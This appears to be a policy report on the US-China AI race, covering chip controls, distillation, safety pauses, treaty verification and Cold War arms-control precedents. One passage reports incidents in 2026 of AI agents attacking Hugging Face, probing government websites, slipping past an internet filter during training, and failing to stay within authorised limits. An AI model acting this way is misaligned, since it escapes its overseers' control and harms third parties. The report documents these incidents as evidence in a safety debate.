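80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of compute should put it about 13 months behind, but finds a gap of six and a half months in practice, so something other than compute must be making up the difference.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may be one way Chinese companies narrow the American lead despite chip controls. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. Chip controls cannot stop distillation because it requires only access to a model that an American company already sells.

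Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks people exaggerate the effect of distillation. He agrees that answers from leading models are an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, but he doesn't think they are the main source of Chinese progress, which he would expect to continue without them. If he is right, Chinese companies are getting more from their chips by other means, such as better algorithms. They would need to, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

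If distillation advances Chinese models by six months, American companies could double their lead by preventing it, but if it advances them by only one or two, a crackdown would inconvenience many legitimate customers for a small gain. Whether Chinese progress slowed after a successful crackdown would show which estimate is right.

### What would have happened without the controls

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months while the controls were in force, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been if China had been free to buy American chips. American companies already had the best models when the controls began in 2022. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and the Chinese government to spend more on its own chip industry.

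This rough calculation assumes, based on figures from 80,000 Hours, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Applying this to ChinaTalk's total and Epoch's smuggling estimates gives the following results.

| Change in China's position | Effect on its lag |
|---|---|
| It loses its smuggled chips (central estimate) | About 1 month longer |
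| It loses its smuggled chips (highest estimate) | About 4 months longer |
| It loses a third of its compute, the share that the Institute for Progress expects overseas rental to supply by the end of 2027 | About 2 months longer |
| It can no longer distil American models, if this equals a fourfold increase in chips | About 6½ months longer |
| Its compute doubles | About 3 months shorter |
| Its compute quadruples | About 6½ months shorter |

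The results are only as exact as the inputs, and the calculation assumes that every doubling has the same effect. Still, it suggests why both sides can find support in the evidence. Closing any one leak in the chip supply would probably add only a few months to the lead, but if lifting the controls let China quadruple its compute, the present lead would disappear.

China might not buy that many chips, given how few H200s it let in during 2026. Supply is also limited. Amazon expects to be short of compute for its own customers through 2027, so a chip that is not sold to China goes to another buyer, usually an American one. While the shortage lasts, the controls therefore widen the gap by both reducing China's compute and increasing America's.

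### Whether the controls have failed

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks US controls have failed to preserve a lead and have done a lot of damage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, his mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, cites DeepSeek, which built strong models despite the controls, and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He concludes that the United States cannot stop Chinese companies from keeping pace.

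Triolo estimates that disruption from the controls has cost chip and equipment makers in America and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. China has retaliated with its own controls on minerals. The US government justifies the policy by pointing to military uses, but Triolo says the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. He also thinks the policy prevents agreement on AI safety, since no worldwide rules can work without China. He worries most that if the Chinese government believed American companies were close to a decisive AI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

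The strongest reply is evidence about production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which the American controls cover. Huawei has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, along with slower substitutes. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to improve by 2030. The main obstacle would then be Huawei's chips themselves, which Epoch expects to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's, partly because Huawei lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing.

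Other estimates are similar. David Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute, cites figures from the Institute for Progress that put Huawei's output in 2026 at 1 to 2% of American production. He adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of a compute shortage. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Feith and the Council both want to keep the controls, but the Chinese companies' complaints are harder to dismiss as advocacy.

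This evidence goes against Triolo's prediction about Huawei, at least for this decade. If the controls had created a strong Chinese competitor, it should be producing more than a few percent of Nvidia's output four years later. The evidence supports him more on models, where a huge advantage in compute has produced a lead of well under a year. His estimate of the costs needs some adjustment because Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it does not sell to China, though a maker of chip equipment may not be able to do the same. The risk to Taiwan remains, and measures of chip output cannot show how much the controls have added to it.

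The controls probably preserve a lead of months. Amodei appears to be correct that China is several years behind in making chips, but much of that advantage disappears by the time a model is finished.

### What developers did with their time in 2026

The second claim is that the leader will use its lead for safety. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

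The change supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because it explicitly makes caution depend on being ahead. If the rule also counts American competitors, a developer only weeks ahead of one of them would have no duty to pause, even if China were far behind.

Both leading American developers paused some of their work anyway that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face". In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" that it also held back its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. Anthropic said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and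 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would end the pause once it had better safeguards, but gave no date. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

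These decisions are evidence that developers will give up time and money for safety even when no law forces them to. Shelving a finished product is expensive for a company with close competitors. But the companies were mostly responding to things that had already gone wrong. In a planned use of the lead, a developer would decide in advance to spend several months studying its models before making them more capable. Most of the pauses also covered only part of a company's work, and a developer that shelves a release can still use the model internally or build the next one.

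The industry did not stop together either. Reuters reported that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown and in the same week that OpenAI was halting its training. Amodei had not asked for a complete stop, so the release did not break a promise, but it does show that a company that pauses alone risks having competitors release new models in the meantime.

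### How far a few months would go

The table compares OpenAI's two-week pause in August, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, with leads of four, eight and 13 months. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the lead over open-weight models was four months, and CAISI estimated that the lead over China was eight. Compute alone might produce a 13-month lead if nobody copied American models.

| Time spent on safety | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead | Share of a 13-month lead |
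|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| One year | 300% | 150% | 92% |
| Two years | 600% | 300% | 185% |

A two-week pause would hardly affect the lead, even if it covered all of a developer's work. The United States could have taken several such pauses in 2026 and stayed ahead of China. Taking an extra year is not feasible unless China also slows down or American companies first widen their lead, and taking two years would not be feasible even without any copying. By the rough rule used earlier, a two-year lead from compute alone would require about 170 times as much compute as China has.

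A leader gains the same total time by slowing down as by stopping. At half speed, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months, but the leader makes eight months' progress in that time, so it gains only eight months. This assumes that China continues at its current speed. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down when there were no newer American models to copy, and the lead would last longer. A leader that keeps its best models private for a while might therefore gain time in two ways, though it would give up income and the public would know less about what it had built.

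Amodei acknowledges that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at seemed to her to imply that a larger lead is always better.

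She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological. Each time tests show China behind, people point to another strength that might let it catch up, but she doubts that most of these would close the gap during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use that power fully for AI. It also trains many researchers, but of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

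Her explanation fits how some officials have talked about the lead. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". His estimate was close to CAISI's. Amodei would use some of those months for safety if other companies in democracies did the same, while Sacks treated all of them as needed for the race. Widening the lead to 13 months would not settle that difference, because someone who thinks every month counts could still think all 13 were needed for the race.

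## Would the United States and China keep an agreement, and could it be checked?

A developer that will not give up its lead alone might slow down if its rivals had to slow down too. The treaties and joint projects described earlier depend on this, and they would work only if the United States and China both preferred limits over winning and each could find out when the other cheated. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development, so the evidence about what they want has to come from their speeches, budgets and laws.

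### How the idea of a race took hold in Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concluded that the narrative of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and three co-authors traced the narrative's history in an April 2026 paper, and one of those co-authors retells it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

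In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

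Under President Biden, officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it could dominate the others for good. They responded by restricting China's access to chips. President Trump's advisers also described a race, but with a different goal. Sriram Krishnan, one of them, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology instead of China's, which is a reason to sell chips widely.

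Companies also cited the race with China as a reason to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and connected every proposal to the rivalry.

This history gives good reason to distrust the people who spread this message, many of whom made money from it, but it does not settle whether they were wrong. Wang could have been right about China while selling software to the Pentagon. The accounts are also not independent of each other, because Transformer's author helped to write the paper and Rendall and colleagues rely on the same research. Paul Triolo separately reached a similar view in The Cairo Review, where he writes that winner-takes-all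 thinking has taken over American policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. If that is right, there should be little sign of China trying to win.

### What Chinese leaders and companies say

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, describes hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies competing to sell AI with immediate uses, and a Communist Party that treats AI as one tool of government among many. He works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and his main source is one unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert acknowledged that China's biggest AI companies are also pursuing AGI, but said that AGI does not drive Party policy. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings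 Institution, had more evidence for a similar account. He told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI is not their goal.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the strongest case against this view. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Beijing's city government and the national science ministry had backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The paper also cites the national "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

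Some of this evidence is weak. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the phrases the Jamestown Foundation quotes from it are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is clearer evidence of official interest in AGI, since it commits the government to exploring paths to it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention the term. According to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the drafters listed AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the Chinese term, which can be ambiguous, can't mean those models here. But they left AGI out of the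 plan's summary, and the government's more concrete targets are for putting AI to use. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will soon change everything.

Company founders are less cautious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to Chan's newsletter High Capacity, the founder of Moonshot said he named the company after its mission to reach AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told NBC News that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in superintelligence, so it was wrong to think of China as focused solely on applications. She associated that interest mainly with smaller companies such as DeepSeek.

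American developers mostly expect software-writing AI to build its own successors. Qian finds that leading Chinese researchers more often expect human-level AI to need robots or other contact with the physical world, which would take longer. This may be partly because that view suits China, which has many factories and few advanced chips.

An organization can work on self-improving AI without calling it that. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. An agreement to limit such work would therefore have to describe the activity in detail, because a ban that covered only projects with that stated aim would miss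 both.

### What the two countries spend and regulate

Spending supports the view that China is not racing to build superintelligence. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

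But a country's spending depends on what it can buy as well as what it wants. Chan attributes China's approach partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so the same leaders might act differently if they had more of both. The government is already behaving as if it were in a race over chips, and Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the new Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies. A strong chip industry would help with robots and hospitals, and also with superintelligence if Beijing later decided to pursue it.

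Companies have provided most of the money for advanced AI in the United States. The government's contribution has been mainly rhetoric about winning a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the AI Action Plan calls it imperative that America win. But Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as though it were racing.

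Neither government limits how powerful a model a company may train. China requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, mainly to control the chatbots' output. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no official pressure to stop publishing their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and California has since passed a disclosure law for models trained above that threshold.

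This evidence suggests that China's government wants to lead in AI and has begun to take AGI seriously, but has not organised a race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about that, although he understates how openly Chinese companies now talk about superintelligence. In the United States, the government often talks about a race, but companies are the ones racing.

Beijing might therefore give up superintelligence fairly readily, because few of its plans depend on it. It would find a limit on chips or large general models much harder to accept, because it is counting on those to modernise its economy. Even a narrow limit on superintelligence would require Washington to restrain some of America's most valuable companies in the work they are spending the most on.

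Neither preference is fixed, because American talk of a race could still push China into joining one. Such talk also affects the debate inside China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the United States published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

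### Whether they would keep their word

Both countries' records give some reason to doubt that they would keep an agreement. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, less than three years after concluding it, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. An American president can abandon most agreements a predecessor made without asking Congress. Policy can also shift under a single president, as American chip policy did several times in 2025.

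A Chinese study from Fudan University finds that three successive US administrations used different methods but all treated China as America's most important rival in AI. A Chinese negotiator who accepts this finding will expect Washington to use any agreement to preserve its lead.

Two governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if cheating would gain them little and the other side would discover it quickly. Much therefore depends on how hard it would be to hide a forbidden AI project.

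### The size of a forbidden project

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a country wants to complete one secretly in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Its chips would together have to perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run needs about 32,000 chips.

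With servers and cooling, each chip might use 1.4 kilowatts, or 45 megawatts for the whole project, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. A project of this size would be difficult to hide completely, but it could easily pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. A cheater willing to take a year instead of 90 days would need only 8,000 chips, and fewer if they were newer chips, which each do more work.

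### Counting the chips

The simplest check is a register of every advanced chip. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were where the register listed them. Hatz describes several proposals that build on this idea. They focus on chips because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

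A register could reveal that 32,000 chips had gone missing, or that someone was collecting them in one place. It could not show what the chips were doing, and chips sold before it existed would be hard to track. This is a serious gap, because ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, a difference large enough for more than 90 secret runs like the one in the example. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors. Chan cites plans for Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and for Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, to deliver 500,000.

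No international register of AI chips exists in 2026. Manufacturers know their first customers, and the November US rule requires exporters to ask whom a data centre serves. Nvidia has also developed optional software that lets data-centre operators track their chips, including their location. These records could be a starting point for a register, but they belong to companies or to one government, and smugglers avoid them.

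### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips with the register, measure the building's electricity use, and trace the cables. The cables could help show what the chips are used for, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while much smaller groups can answer customers' questions. An agreement could require operators to keep chips in small groups with slow connections between them, making the hardware poorly suited to large training runs. Hatz reports that Hickey draws a similar lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987: inspection works better when permitted and forbidden systems look different.

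Inspectors would find it harder to check a data centre that trains some models legally. They could see that the chips were busy, but not whether the work was one forbidden run or twenty permitted ones. A developer could also train a model in a data centre that inspectors do not know about, or spread the run over several sites, which would make it slower.

The main political obstacle is giving inspectors access to data centres. They could learn enough to copy a rival's methods, and the same building may hold military work. Hatz cites Ding's finding that the United States and its rivals shared complex nuclear safety technology only where trust was high, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could provide some experience of checking without leaks. But no agreement lets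 American and Chinese officials inspect data centres in each other's countries.

### Records kept by the chips

Chips could also keep records of their own work, using a method the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full account of every large training run and show it to inspectors in a secure facility. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to confirm the account, then check a random sample of chips to see whether their fingerprints matched declared work.

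Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If 32,000 of 2.8 million chips were involved in a secret run, a random sample of about 260 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This is the only one of the methods that could directly show what the chips had computed. But it works only for chips that inspectors know about and whose records the owner cannot alter. The owner keeps the chips for years, and a government has plenty of engineers who could try to alter the records.

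Part of the technology is already on the market. An H100 can produce a signed statement of which basic software it is running, and cloud companies use this to reassure customers. No chips on sale keep the training records that Shavit's method requires, and most chips already in use would need software changes to do so. The two countries would also have to agree on who designs the system. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip had a hidden means of tracking it or switching it off, which the company denied. A record-keeping chip designed only by Americans would raise the same suspicion.

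### Intelligence and whistleblowers

The other methods depend on what a country declares, so intelligence agencies have to look for what it has not declared. They can use satellites to find large data centres, track purchases of transformers and networking equipment, intercept messages, and recruit people inside a project, as Soviet intelligence did in the Manhattan Project.

Intelligence is the only one of these methods that already operates at full scale. But it can be wrong, and an agency often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its sources. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments claimed to know that it had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors had found none, and later searches confirmed that the stockpiles did not exist. An accusation of cheating on an AI agreement would be more convincing if inspectors could visit the sites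 an agency identified.

Employees may be the best source on what a computation is for. A large training run needs many engineers, and some of them might object to breaking a treaty. A 2025 California law protects employees of leading AI developers who report serious dangers. An engineer in China who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution for spying, and an American who revealed a classified one would risk prison. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a violation by an American company than one by either government. An agreement could offer them asylum and a confidential way to contact inspectors, but even then few people would take the risk.

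These methods are more useful together. A cheater who keeps chips off the register avoids the fingerprint check but has to build a secret data centre, which satellites might find. One who uses a declared data centre has to falsify the chips' records. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baker concludes that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already carried out, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

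### How better algorithms shrink the target

Inspectors would also have to detect smaller training runs as algorithms improve, because reaching the same capability would take less computation. The table applies two rates of decline to the 90-day run. Under the rate behind MIRI's draft treaty, the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, and the second rate is slower.

| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if computation falls by two-thirds a year | Chips needed if it falls by half a year |
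|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 130 | 1,000 |

At the faster rate, the project would need fewer than 750 H100s after about three and a half years, too few for the American rule of November 2026 to require a licence. After four years it would use about 0.6 megawatts, roughly as much as a large office building, and satellites would be of little help in detecting it. At the slower rate, it would take about five and a half years to fall to the 750-chip threshold.

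Governments could respond by lowering the limit on training runs every year. This would keep the permitted models about equally capable, but inspectors would have to watch more and more small data centres, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. A limit on compute would probably also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. MIRI's proposed ban on some of this research would be harder to check than anything in the table, because a researcher can do much of it on a few chips.

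Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will be enough to build superintelligence in the long run. They think it may be more practical to steer AI towards forms that help defenders than to restrict it indefinitely. Inspections could still give researchers several years to learn how to control advanced AI, more than the United States could get from its present lead over China. But that time would be limited, and if a treaty were signed later, inspectors would have a smaller target to find from the start.

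### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

The first attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make the first concession. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the authority's inspections and punishments were in operation.

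Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out inspections separately. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union continued its bomb project and tested its first bomb in 1949.

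Hatz's review lists secrecy, American domestic politics, growing Cold War tension and worries about sovereignty as causes besides the order, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. But the order made an existing suspicion worse. Boudreaux, whom Hatz cites, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage will look just as unfair to its rivals.

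An AI agreement could easily repeat this. If inspections came first, China would have to reveal where its chips were, including the smuggled ones, while American companies continued to train larger models. The information would help American officials stop smuggling and, in a war, choose targets. If limits came first, American companies would have to stop training larger models without knowing whether Chinese companies had.

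The two countries could avoid both problems by moving in small steps at the same time. Each might register a tenth of its chips and open one data centre to inspectors, then accept a limit on the largest training runs, and then move to the next tenth. Neither would ever have given up much more than the other. The American lead would also help. With a six-month lead, the United States could resume work and still be ahead even if inspectors took two months to discover that China was cheating. China has no such lead, so it would probably ask for something else in return, such as more chips. Amodei argues that export controls should stay in place during the talks, which would rule that out and leave China in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

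In other ways the comparison with 1946 is misleading. Only the United States had the bomb then, while both countries now have advanced models, a few months apart. A country that had destroyed its bombs would have needed months or years to replace them, but a company that stops training keeps its chips, staff and models and could start again within days. Being the first to stop is therefore less dangerous with AI, but the decision is also easier to reverse.

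The other differences mostly make AI harder to control. Chips give off no radiation that an inspector could detect. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights. Inspectors who find a secret bomb factory can close it, but by the time they find a secret training run, there may already be several copies of the finished model on hard drives. By 1946 the world had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas governments still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

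The nuclear precedent also suggests that inspections could take a long time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors now check nuclear sites around the world, began work in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. If the computation needed to train a model fell by two-thirds every year for eleven years, which is far from certain, a single H100 could complete the 90-day run in the example.

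## Can states restrict each other's technology and still cooperate on AI risk?

Governments can warn each other of accidents without inspections, which may take years to arrange. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for such warnings, and in November Washington tightened its chip controls again. Critics in both countries doubt that the two policies can last together. During the Cold War, Western governments maintained a similar combination of restrictions and cooperation for decades.

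### Export controls and arms control in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated all their Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons while the United States and its allies were restricting technology sales to Communist countries. The allies coordinated these restrictions through CoCom, a committee that began work in January 1950 and lasted until 1994. Its members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to Communist countries, including weapons, nuclear equipment, and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. CoCom had no founding treaty, and any member could block an exception to the lists.

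The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union came first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed messages, which they encrypted with a commercially available Norwegian machine so that neither had to reveal its own ciphers. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were flying only to help a damaged American ship. A 1971 agreement also required each side to notify the other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

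The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. In 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers and signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Trade disputes did some damage to these talks but did not end them. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. Moscow abandoned a 1972 trade agreement in response, but the arms talks continued. In 1987 the public learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Washington was furious, but it still signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that December. The worst breakdown came after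 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the second SALT treaty, and Washington also tightened its export policy, but the invasion caused both decisions.

This combination was possible because both sides feared nuclear war and because the export controls and the treaties covered different things. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missiles without the West selling the Soviets any computers. The embargo was also two decades old when SALT began, so Moscow had no reason to see it as a response to the talks.

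With AI, the chips that the United States withholds from China are the same ones that a serious agreement would have to count and limit. American chip policy also changes often, sometimes within days of a summit. China trades far more with the West than the Soviet Union did and can retaliate by withholding minerals. Because private companies own the most advanced models, a government may not know about an accident until a company reports it.

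China has also been more willing than the Soviet Union was to suspend communication during disputes. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI channel might therefore close when the two countries most needed it, though these disputes were about Taiwan and the balloon, not chip controls.

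### Talks on AI from 2023 to 2025

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the first joint declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and committed to cooperate, but set no limits. Later that month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

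Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, but they did support each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations in 2024.

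In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific commitment the two governments had made on AI, though it was probably easy to make, since neither was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan that October. According to Sun, both governments said after the meeting that they would continue to cooperate on AI.

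Researchers began meeting before officials did. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and both have published reports on terminology. Defining terms is useful preparation, because a duty to report a "loss of control" accomplishes little if the two governments understand the phrase differently.

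### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Tsinghua volume says that he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on AI guardrails. Both governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase used in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship.

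The September summit in Washington produced the clearest agreement on AI so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed an incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in almost identical texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

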